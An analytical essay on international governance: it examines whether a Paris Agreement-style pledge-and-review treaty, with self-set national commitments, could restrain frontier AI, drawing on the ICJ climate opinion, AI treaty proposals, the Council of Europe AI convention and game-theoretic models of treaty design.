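# Pledge-and-review as a model for an AI treaty: could self-set national commitments restrain frontier AI?

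## How pledge-and-review works under the Paris Agreement

Pledge-and-review is a treaty design in which each state sets its own commitment and accepts common duties to report on it, submit it to review and renew it. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty adopted on 12 December 2015. Each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and sets its own target without having to negotiate it with anyone. The common rules cover when to submit the plan, what to report, who examines the report and when the next plan is due. Some writers on AI governance have proposed copying this design for the most capable AI systems. Whether a copy could restrain any state or developer depends a good deal on which steps in the Paris Agreement are mandatory and which are only recommended.

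### Why negotiators gave up agreed targets

Pledge-and-review dates from June 1991, when delegates met in Geneva to negotiate the first climate convention. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1991), several delegations wanted the convention to contain specific commitments, while others wanted a flexible system that let each country adopt its own strategy. Japan proposed a "pledge and review process" in an informal paper, included in the United Nations' *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991). A post on a climate history blog, All Our Yesterdays' *June 23, 1991* (2025), presents the proposal as a compromise between the United States, which refused targets, and the other industrialised countries, which wanted binding targets with timetables. Governments would sign a convention without targets, pledge what they could, and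 review the pledges at agreed intervals. One delegation immediately objected that pledge-and-review without a link to commitments would not bring developed and developing countries closer together.

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), signed in 1992, gave developed countries only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the parties instead negotiated a legally binding numerical target for each developed country, while developing countries took on no new commitments. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice counted 37 states and the European Union with such targets, which together required an average cut of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Kyoto also had a compliance body with an enforcement branch.

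The Kyoto Protocol's problem was its limited coverage. Bodansky (2016) notes in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that Kyoto's targets applied to countries with about a quarter of global emissions when the protocol came into force. Few governments wanted a second round of targets. The parties did agree on one for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that created it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

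The Copenhagen conference of 2009 produced the Copenhagen Accord instead of the new treaty many had hoped for. The Accord was a political agreement under which each participating country listed its own pledge. The legal commentary *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* describes this as the approach the United States preferred and judges the result "as much a capitulation as a compromise". According to Bodansky (2021) in *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note for the United Nations' law library, some pledges were so vague that other governments could not tell what the country was promising.

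The negotiations that led to Paris began in 2011, largely because the European Union and the small island states wanted an agreement with legal force again. They got a treaty without binding targets. Bodansky, a law professor and former climate coordinator at the US State Department who attended the Paris conference as an adviser, explains why in his 2016 article. A duty to *achieve* NDCs would have given them the same status as Kyoto's targets, which the United States, China and India had already rejected. The European Union then sought a duty to *implement* them instead, but the United States refused that too. It argued that binding pledges might drive states away, or lead those that stayed to promise less for fear of falling short. The American negotiators also had a domestic reason to refuse. They wanted obligations that the president could accept on his own authority, which meant obligations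 that were procedural, that the Senate had already approved in 1992, or that matched existing US law.

The argument about fear of falling short is plausible, but nobody had shown it to be true. Bodansky concedes that empirical studies had not definitively established to what extent legal force makes an agreement more effective. The European Union and the United States could agree on strong procedural rules. According to the research project ENSURED (2025), the hope was that these rules, along with transparency and soft peer pressure, would draw states into deeper cooperation over time.

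More than 180 states had submitted a pledge, called an intended contribution, by the time the Paris conference opened, so governments could see roughly what they were signing up to. The last point they settled there was the wording of a provision on developed countries' targets. The draft said "shall" where the negotiators had intended "should", and they had to correct it before the text could pass.

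### One state through the five-year cycle

The fuss over a verb makes sense once one knows how lawyers read treaties. "Shall" generally creates a legal obligation and "should" makes a recommendation, while "will" usually states what the parties expect of one another. A treaty can contain all of these and still be a treaty. Bodansky makes the point against Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, who had called Paris "essentially a statement of good intentions". In the official text, the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the main steps have the following force:

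| Step | Article | Key wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an NDC every five years | 4.2, 4.9 | "shall" | Binding |
| Go further than the previous NDC | 4.3 | "will represent a progression" | An expectation for Bodansky, a binding standard for the International Court of Justice |
| Choose an economy-wide emissions target (developed countries) | 4.4 | "should" | Recommendation |
| Pursue measures at home aimed at the target | 4.2 | "shall pursue" | Binding as a duty of effort, on the Court's reading |
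| Achieve the target | none | none | Not binding |
| Report emissions and progress | 13.7 | "shall" | Binding |
| Undergo expert review and take part in questioning by other governments | 13.11 | "shall" | Binding |
| Assess collective progress every five years | 14 | "shall" | Binding on the parties as a body |

Each state chooses the content of its nationally determined contribution (NDC), but must include the information others need to understand it. The latest NDCs were due in February 2025. The secretariat records each submitted NDC in a public register. Article 27 forbids reservations, which states often use to exempt themselves from parts of a treaty they dislike. This ban constrains governments little, because they write the demanding part, the NDC, themselves.

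States disagree about how much freedom they have in setting their NDCs. Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will" go beyond the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Bodansky treats this as a shared expectation in his 2021 note. Just Security reports that the United States and Kuwait argued before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, that nobody could review the content of an NDC. The judges unanimously disagreed. They read "will" as prescriptive, held that a state's discretion is limited, and concluded that each state must do its utmost, so that all the NDCs together are capable of meeting the temperature goal. They did not define "highest possible ambition". The advisory opinion does not bind states, though the legal textbook chapter *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* describes it as an authoritative statement of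 the law. On the Court's view, a government that submits a weaker target than its last one is therefore probably in breach, but the treaty's own procedures offer no obvious forum for establishing that.

Article 4.2 then obliges parties to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving their NDCs. Bodansky reads this narrowly, as a duty to pursue measures but not to implement the NDC, let alone achieve it. The International Court of Justice read it more broadly, as an obligation of conduct. Under that reading, a state breaches the obligation if it fails to make a proper effort, but not merely by missing its target. A proper effort may include legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement system, and it extends to the activities of private companies.

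Most of what the Paris Agreement requires is procedural. A *procedural duty* is an obligation to do something such as report, update a pledge or attend a review, whatever the pledge says. A *substantive commitment* is what a state promises to achieve or refrain from, such as an emissions cut. The procedural duties are largely common to all parties and binding, while each state decides the size of its substantive commitment, subject to whatever limits the Court's reading imposes. A state that halves its emissions but files no reports has therefore broken the treaty, while one that files every report on time may not have, even if it misses its target by a wide margin.

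Countries report every two years, and the second set of reports is due on 31 December 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*. Each report has two compulsory parts. One is an inventory of the greenhouse gases the country emits and absorbs, which it must compile using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The other is the information needed to track progress towards the country's NDC. The country chooses its own indicators for this but must disclose them. Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet a rule can claim leeway if they explain what capacity they lack and estimate when they will have it.

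Technical experts then examine the report. They check it against the common guidelines, consider how far the state has implemented and achieved its NDC, and point out where the state could improve. Their tasks under Article 13 do not include judging whether the target was high enough. The state must then take part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", a session where other governments can question it. The whole process must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and must respect national sovereignty.

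Pledge-and-review is supposed to work through reputational enforcement, which is pressure to comply that comes from exposure and criticism instead of legal penalties. Bodansky describes two ways that review creates this pressure. It makes others more likely to notice and criticise a country's poor performance, which gives the country more reason to avoid performing poorly, and it gives the treaty's supporters inside the country something to campaign with. Both depend on the country's report containing enough information for an outsider to tell a poor performance from a good one.

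Every five years the parties also hold a global stocktake to assess whether all their pledges together are enough to meet the common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The first stocktake, in 2023, found the parties collectively off track. Work on the second was due to start in 2026, according to C2ES's *Delivering on the Targets and Signals from the First Global Stocktake*, and the treaty's timetable puts its conclusion in 2028. The result must inform each party's next NDC, due on 11 February 2030. But the stocktake does not divide the shortfall among countries, and under Article 14 each government responds "in a nationally determined manner", so a government can accept the finding and still conclude that others should do more.

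If the state skips a step, its case may reach a committee of twelve members elected by the parties. Article 15 makes this committee "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a party fails to submit an NDC or a compulsory report, or when a report departs from the rules in a "significant and persistent" way. When the committee met in July 2026, forty-five countries had still not submitted the NDC due in February 2025, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Twelve of them had ignored the committee's repeated enquiries, and it decided to invite those twelve to its next meeting.

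A state can also withdraw under Article 28 by giving written notice, once the treaty has been in force for that state for three years. The withdrawal normally takes effect one year after the notice is received. A state that withdraws from the 1992 convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. The United States has withdrawn from both (Cogswell, 2026, *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do*).

### What an AI version would have to govern

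*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year can be unremarkable two years later, so a pledge about frontier AI cannot simply name the models it covers. Developers produce these models by training, a very long computation in which software adjusts billions of internal values until the model predicts its data well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but lawmakers have found it convenient because developers can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

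The AI counterpart of an NDC would be a *national AI commitment*, a safety pledge that a state sets for itself under a treaty. It might be a ceiling on training compute, or a promise that developers in the country will test their models before release. Paris won almost universal acceptance by requiring governments to follow common procedures while letting each decide what to pledge. Wide membership has some value in itself in climate policy, since every country emits. But only a few countries host developers of frontier models, and an AI treaty would restrain very little if they stayed out, even with 190 signatures. If they joined, they might show *restraint*, meaning that they slow, limit or forgo AI development they would otherwise have carried out. Or they might pledge only what they were going to do anyway, and still report on it every two years.

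## Proposals for an AI version and the legal duties it would contain

The most explicit proposal for an "AI Paris Agreement" would be much stricter than the original. In *What AI Governance Demands*, Ana Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, admires the climate treaty for its voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation. But she also draws on nuclear non-proliferation to argue that governments that don't trust each other need testing, limits and verification. Her agreement would contain common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports and shared evaluation standards. It would also protect model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from theft, set rules for using AI in sensitive sectors and require independent testing of the riskiest systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on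 those who ignored their commitments.

The Paris negotiators left out that last power, which helped them persuade almost every country to join. Palacio writes that the United States and China each believe that falling behind in AI would leave them vulnerable, but she does not explain why either would give an international body that power. She also concedes that the output of AI systems is hard to verify and that capabilities spread easily once they exist as software. The part she borrows from arms control would therefore be harder to run for AI than for nuclear material.

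*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 abstract in the National University of Singapore's collection, stays closer to the Paris Agreement. It starts from the view that imposed goals do not attract more participants and that complete freedom to set goals does not produce results, and it proposes a compromise that combines voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. States would phase it in, with technical help and allowances for developing countries, and would have separate arrangements for different domains of AI. Separate arrangements suit uses such as medicine or policing, but they fit frontier AI less well because the same model can answer medical questions, write software and help with a cyberattack.

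Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, updated in February 2025, questions the same precedent. It accepts that letting governments choose their own targets probably led more of them to join. But a government can then promise too little because it expects no consequences. Governments may also hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own record. Only two or three governments' AI pledges matter much, so they could easily keep up this mutual silence, although rivals also have a motive to accuse each other. According to the article, most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than any climate treaty. The article still sees some value in a broad agreement as a symbol that diplomacy is possible, but that doesn't mean the agreement would restrain governments.

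In *After Paris*, Jared Perlo (2025), then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats the climate talks as a warning, because governments needed 21 years of conferences to reach a pact whose core emissions provisions do not bind. He wants the international AI summits to start serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements and to have draft text ready before severe risks become concrete. But the history he recounts partly undercuts his proposal. By his account, the United States' refusal to ratify the binding Kyoto Protocol essentially scuttled it, and he concludes that negotiators must consider what legislatures at home will accept. That same consideration was one reason the Paris negotiators dropped binding targets.

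Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would itself fix a training-compute threshold rather than let states choose one. Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further and propose caps on the scale of training, tracking of AI chips and a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence. They believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a similar appeal to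 governments for common limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

Much of this disagreement is about whether willing signatories or demanding terms are harder to get. A fixed limit restrains any state that signs and obeys it, but the states that matter may never sign. A Paris-style treaty is easier to sign, so its value depends on what it would oblige signatories to do.

### Six duties and what they leave open

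Palacio lists topics without drafting treaty clauses. Replacing climate plans with national AI commitments in the Paris Agreement's wording, and adding the incident reports she wants, would produce six duties.

| Duty | What a breach would look like | What a state could still lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a national AI commitment | The deadline passes and the state has filed nothing | File one page promising to keep its existing law |
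| Include specified information | The state promises "responsible development" without naming the developers covered or the authority in charge | Describe a trivial promise in full detail |
| Report incidents | A developer tells its government that someone has stolen a model, and the government stays silent past the deadline | Report the theft and change nothing |
| Accept review | The state boycotts the session or withholds documents that the treaty lists | Attend, answer the questions and reject every recommendation |
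| Update on schedule | The renewal date passes without a new commitment | File the old commitment again |
| Not weaken the commitment | The state raises its own ceiling on training compute | Keep the ceiling while better algorithms let developers build stronger models under it |

The duty to submit a pledge is the easiest to police. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice classed the equivalent Paris duty as an obligation of result, which means that a state that fails to file is in breach even if it tried. The duty to renew works the same way, but the five-year interval would have to be shorter because frontier models become outdated so quickly. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states revisit their compute threshold at least once a year, and another suggests every couple of months. Few foreign ministries could renegotiate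 a national pledge that often, so a workable treaty would probably let technical staff adjust the numbers between renewals.

The detailed rules under the Paris Agreement require each party to explain why it considers its climate plan fair and ambitious in light of its circumstances. An AI treaty could go further and require each state to say what its developers would have done without the pledge. A government could give a self-serving answer, but outsiders could compare it with the companies' announced plans. Without this requirement, a state could comply fully by setting a ceiling far above any training run its companies intend and describing that ceiling accurately.

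Incident reporting has no counterpart in the Paris Agreement, and it would be the only one of the six duties to cover events rather than plans. It would apply even to a state that had pledged nothing of substance. It would also be the easiest duty to make meaningless. A government knows only what developers tell it, so the clause would have to require each state to make its developers report to it first. The treaty would need its own definition of an incident, since a state that wrote its own could exclude anything embarrassing. It would also have to cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. Otherwise, a government could lawfully say nothing about a failure inside a laboratory until the model reached the public.

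The rule against weakening is harder to apply to AI than to emissions. A government that promised a 40 per cent cut in emissions and now promises 30 has clearly weakened its commitment. But if a government replaces a compute ceiling with a promise that outside experts will test every model before release, whether the new commitment is weaker depends on the ceiling, the tests and what happens when a model fails them. A drafter could require each new commitment to keep every element of the last one, but a government that knows it can never withdraw a promise has a reason to promise little at the start.

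A government could comply with the wording of all six duties without any developer training a model later or smaller than it otherwise would. For example, a government that hosts several frontier developers could pledge that each will publish a safety policy of its own design. It could then name a ministry, file its incident reports, send a delegation to the review, and acknowledge the experts' suggestions without acting on them. At renewal, it could add a pledge that companies will review their policies every year.

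### The climate opinion as a test

The International Court of Justice has found that a state's climate plan has legal effect even though the state chooses what it promises. Only parts of the court's reasoning would apply to an AI treaty.

Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement does not specify what a plan must contain, but the Court found that states' discretion is limited. It relied on the phrase "highest possible ambition" and on an article that ties each party's efforts to the purpose of the treaty, including the temperature goal. The Court took the primary goal to be 1.5°C, because later decisions by the parties amounted to an agreement about how to read the text. A plan must therefore be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal. The judges added that the duties to explain and account for climate plans would be meaningless if states had unlimited freedom over what the plans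 contain. They also relied on customary law, which is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It obliges a state to take due care to prevent significant harm to the environment, and in the Court's view that includes taking care when it sets its target.

The opinion addresses conduct like that of the government in the example above. The Court held that a state does not meet a duty to adopt policies under the 1992 climate convention by adopting them "as a mere formality"; the policies must be able to achieve the required goal. It applied the same reasoning to the Paris Agreement, under which filing a plan on time is not enough if its content falls short. According to *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a state in breach may have to stop the wrongful conduct, guarantee that it will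 not recur or make reparation to injured states.

The argument from transparency is the part of this that would apply most easily to AI, since it doesn't depend on any fact about the climate, but it is also the least convincing part. Publishing a pledge is obviously useful even when the state was completely free in writing it, because critics can then see how little it promised, and reputational enforcement depends on their being able to see this.

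The argument from "highest possible ambition" would apply to an AI treaty only if the treaty contained similar words and stated a common purpose definite enough to measure a pledge against. A clause that called the content of each commitment "a matter for that party alone" would give a court little basis for reviewing that content. Governments now have more reason to insist on such a clause. In 2015 a state could accept the word "will" believing that it expressed a hope, but fifteen judges have since treated it as prescriptive.

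The opinion also relied heavily on scientific agreement. The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", partly because the risk is beyond dispute. Experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. Perlo notes that some expect societal-scale harm within a few years, while others think it is decades away. This disagreement would lower the standard of care for AI but not necessarily remove it. The Court also endorsed a precautionary approach, under which a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, but it did so within environmental law.

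The main obstacle to using the customary duty for AI is that the rule the Court applied concerns significant harm *to the environment*. It would cover a data centre's emissions, but not obviously a model that helps a criminal shut down a foreign hospital, or one that escapes its developer's control. To reach those, a lawyer would have to go back to the older principle behind the environmental rule, stated by the Court in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This principle is general, and so is the idea of due care, which the 2025 opinion takes partly from a case about genocide. But "knowingly" is a demanding condition. And while an attack on another country's power grid violates that country's rights, training a model that *could* carry one out does not obviously do so. The older principle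 would therefore apply more readily to the misuse of AI than to its development, which is what a treaty on frontier AI is supposed to restrain.

Responsibility would be easier to assign for a disaster caused by a single AI model than for climate damage, because the model would have an identifiable developer and a government with authority over that developer. Climate damage comes from the combined emissions of every country, so the Court had to explain why a state can owe a duty of care even when nobody can isolate its share of the harm.

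The gap in customary law would matter most for states that stayed outside the treaty. Leaving the Paris Agreement does not end a state's climate obligations, and the Court held that a non-party that does not cooperate has the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) highlights the Court's rejection of high emitters' argument that the climate treaties take precedence in defining their obligations. Without an equivalent rule for AI, a government that declined to join would have no comparable burden.

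So the sceptic is wrong about self-set pledges in general but probably right about AI pledges by default. The legal content of AI pledges would depend almost entirely on whether drafters wrote three things into the treaty, none of which is among the six duties: a common objective, a standard that each pledge must meet, and a duty to make a genuine effort to carry out the pledge.

### What states accepted in the Council of Europe's convention

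States have drafted one binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the convention with the declarations, principles and summit statements on AI and finds that only the convention is binding, and only on those that ratify it.

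The convention's rules for private companies resemble Paris-style national pledges, although it does not require such pledges. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the convention's purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a formal declaration, which it may amend at any time. The article does not prohibit a move to a weaker option, although a party may not use its choice to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

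Three declarations show how differently governments can use this freedom. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway declared under the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The European Union did the same and said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures, but its declaration does not identify any. This is the weakness of requiring a declaration without listing what it must contain. On the climate court's reasoning, the reference to the convention's purpose should stop a party from doing nothing at all. But the convention has parties settle disputes through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, so no court would automatically have jurisdiction.

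By contrast, each party must report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private actors. Even a government that chose the lightest option would have to describe its measures in writing. The conference can make recommendations on how to apply the convention, and each party must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The chapter on follow-up does not provide for an international team of experts to examine the reports.

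Very little of this applies to frontier development. The convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research. But if a company trained the world's most capable model and kept it in-house, the convention would mostly not cover it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no obligation directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

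Ratification has been slow even on these terms. The Dutch government's treaty database lists signatures by the European Union and twenty states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, so on this record no government is yet required to report under it.

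## Theory: broad participation, shallow pledges and what high compliance shows

The Council of Europe's AI convention is unusual because it has both modest requirements and few members. Theorists of international cooperation usually expect a treaty to have only one of these problems. For example, Kyoto had narrow coverage, while Paris has easy terms.

Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between participation and *depth*. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspect that deeply cooperative regimes often keep their membership small because of this trade-off, but say they do not know whether it is real. Michael Gilligan has since argued that the trade-off depends on every member having to adopt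 the same policy. If members can promise different amounts, a keen state can go further without driving a reluctant one away. Pledge-and-review allows this, so the weak incentive for any state to make an ambitious pledge is a bigger problem than reluctant states holding keen ones back.

### Ten states that keep their promises

A small example shows why. Ten states face a common danger, and each chooses an amount of restraint, *q*. This places a burden of *q*²/2 on the state, so each further unit adds more to the burden than the last. Each unit is worth 1 to every state, whoever supplies it. A state's payoff is therefore the total restraint of all ten minus its own burden.

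A state acting alone increases its restraint until the marginal cost, *q*, equals its own marginal benefit of 1, so it stops at *q* = 1. Each unit of restraint is worth 10 to the ten states combined, so their joint optimum is *q* = 10. Each state's payoff is 9.5 when all act alone and 50 at the joint optimum.

Suppose the ten states sign a treaty under which each sets its own pledge. Each pledges 1, the amount that suits it, and delivers 1. Compliance would be perfect, but total restraint would be 10 out of an optimal 100, the same as with no treaty. This is *shallow cooperation*, in which states comply because the agreement requires little beyond what they would do anyway.

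Deeper pledges are harder to keep. If all ten states promise some larger amount *x*, a state that secretly goes back to 1 while the others keep their pledges gains (*x* − 1)²/2. At a pledge of 2, a state gains 0.5 from one round of cheating, compared with 8.5 from one round of universal cooperation. At a pledge of 10, it gains 40.5 from either.

Frontier AI fits a different version of the example better, because few countries host the developers. In this version, only two of the ten states can restrain anything, but all ten still benefit. Acting alone, each of the two again picks 1. If they bargain with each other, each counts the other's benefit as well as its own, and they settle on 2 each. The best outcome for all ten states together still requires each of the two to pick 10, but they would never agree to that unaided, because each one's payoff would fall from 2 to −30.

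If the two went from 2 to 10, the other eight would gain 16 each, or 128 in all, while the two would lose 64 combined. The eight could therefore compensate the two for the extra restraint, with money, market access or anything else the two want, and still be better off. A treaty of self-set pledges does not arrange such compensation. The example also leaves out rivalry, which can make restraint more damaging to a state when its competitor shows none.

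### What a good compliance record can hide

Downs and his co-authors argued against scholars who had noticed that states generally obey treaties with little threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

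Their evidence comes partly from arms control. The interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The Americans were building none at the time, and the Soviets could finish those they had started. The second agreement cut launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The article makes a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since most of the emission cuts came before states ratified it.

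The article also models two countries that promise each other lower tariffs, starting from 100 per cent. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Roughly as the model would suggest, when governments agreed on deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic.

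Treaties that made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement are awkward for the thesis. The first strategic arms reduction treaty cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That may be right, but one could explain away almost any deep, unenforced agreement by saying that circumstances had changed, which makes the thesis hard to refute.

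The best statement of the opposing, "managerial" view is *On compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Chayes and Chayes. They don't claim to have measured compliance, and they think nobody can prove in general either that states keep their word or that they break it whenever it suits them. They assume that states tend to comply, and find the assumption useful because governments have too little time to recalculate the value of every treaty. Officials therefore follow the rule by default, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and their remedies are clearer rules, technical help and more transparency.

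Chayes and Chayes also deny that a state's interests are fixed before it negotiates. Preparing a position forces ministries to argue with one another, and governments sometimes discover what they want in the process. The ten-state example excludes such changes by fixing the value of each unit of restraint at 1. If a review persuaded every government that a unit was worth 2 to it, each would choose 2 units without any threat. This seems to be the best managerial argument for an AI treaty, because governments are still forming their views of the danger.

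The diagnosis of breaches applies less well to AI. A small country may fail to report because it has nobody who can evaluate a model, and help would fix that. A country that hosts frontier developers can hire such people, so if it reports badly, it probably prefers to. Chayes and Chayes concede in a footnote that countries can comply fully with commitments that are too weak. Members of the whaling convention fully obeyed their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

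The regulation of oil tankers has lessons for both sides. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Negotiators then changed the rules to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks cost shipowners money and cargo space. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, as the managerial school would stress, but port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. An AI pledge would have a better chance if compliance were visible and violations were penalized, but the Paris design provides only visibility.

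### Do treaties change states or select them?

Members of a treaty may behave better than non-members for reasons other than the treaty. The most careful debate about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

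Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She found that much of the improvement came before countries signed. Beginning about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so signatories were bound to look compliant. She then used a statistical model to try to correct for hidden differences between countries, such as a government's enthusiasm for open markets, and concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain them.

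Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, but signing puts their reputation at stake, so they will try harder than non-signatories when compliance becomes inconvenient. A country that drops its restrictions in order to sign may also be responding to the treaty. If so, von Stein counts part of the treaty's effect as evidence against that effect.

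Simmons and Hopkins also have a strong statistical point. Von Stein estimated the effect at 13 percentage points, against Simmons's 27, and attributed the gap to selection. When Simmons and Hopkins ran her model without its correction for hidden differences, the estimate for countries that had just had restrictions rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap came from other choices, chiefly how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

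Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger case about Article VIII, though the estimate varies enough with technical choices to warrant some caution. The result less clearly supports pledge-and-review. Every Article VIII signatory accepted the same obligation, so signing was informative and breaking the promise was embarrassing. Under a treaty of self-set pledges, only the content of a pledge, not the signature alone, could constrain a state or show its willingness to be constrained.

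The method would not work for an AI treaty either. The debate between Simmons and von Stein drew on some 3,100 yearly observations of countries. An AI treaty would have only two or three states that matter, and no similar states outside it to compare them with.

### Harstad's model of pledge-and-review

The ten-state example assumes that a state free to set its own pledge will consider only itself. In *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (2022), the economist Bård Harstad works out when that is true. In his bargaining game, all states announce pledges at the same time, and each proposes only its own. Every state must then approve the whole set. If any state refuses, they all lose time and start again.

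If every state knows how patient the others are, a state can always offer slightly less than the others expect to get from another round, and they will accept it to avoid the delay. All the states know this, so their pledges sink to what each would have done alone. Uncertainty raises pledges, because a government that isn't sure how much the others will tolerate adds something to reduce the risk of rejection. It adds less if the others tend to be patient at the same moments, and more if there are many of them, since any one of them might refuse.

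The outcome is that each state acts as if it gave some weight, *w*, to every other member's payoff. Full bargaining of the Kyoto kind, where each concession depends on the others', corresponds to a weight of 1. For pledge-and-review, Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, derives a weight between 0 and one half under what he considers reasonable conditions. In the ten-state example, a treaty with *m* members then produces pledges of

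*q* = 1 + *w*(*m* − 1).

The 1 is the state's own benefit, and the rest is the discounted benefit to the other members. Pledges are small because *w* is small.

States are also more willing to join when pledges are small. In Harstad's model, each state decides whether to join before the bargaining starts, knowing that the remaining members will do somewhat less if it stays out. Under full bargaining, a fourth state that joined three others would have to supply 4 units and would get a payoff of 14. If it stayed out and supplied 1 unit, it would get 15.5, so the treaty stops at three members. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives the maximum number of members as 1 + 2/*w*. A weight of 2/9 is just low enough for all ten states to join.

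| Arrangement | Members | Restraint per member | Total restraint | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 1 (each state) | 10 | 9.5 (each state) |
| Full bargaining | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Pledge-and-review, *w* = 2/9 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 25.5 |
| Joint optimum | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

Each member does as much under the shallow procedure as under the deep one, because the larger membership makes up for the smaller weight. The shallow treaty therefore achieves almost twice as much in total as the deep one, though still less than a third of the optimum.

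Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, found that the Kyoto procedure can do better than the Paris one in a related model that also includes investment in technology. In a large set of the economies they considered, Kyoto left some countries better off and none worse off than under the Paris procedure, even though fewer countries joined.

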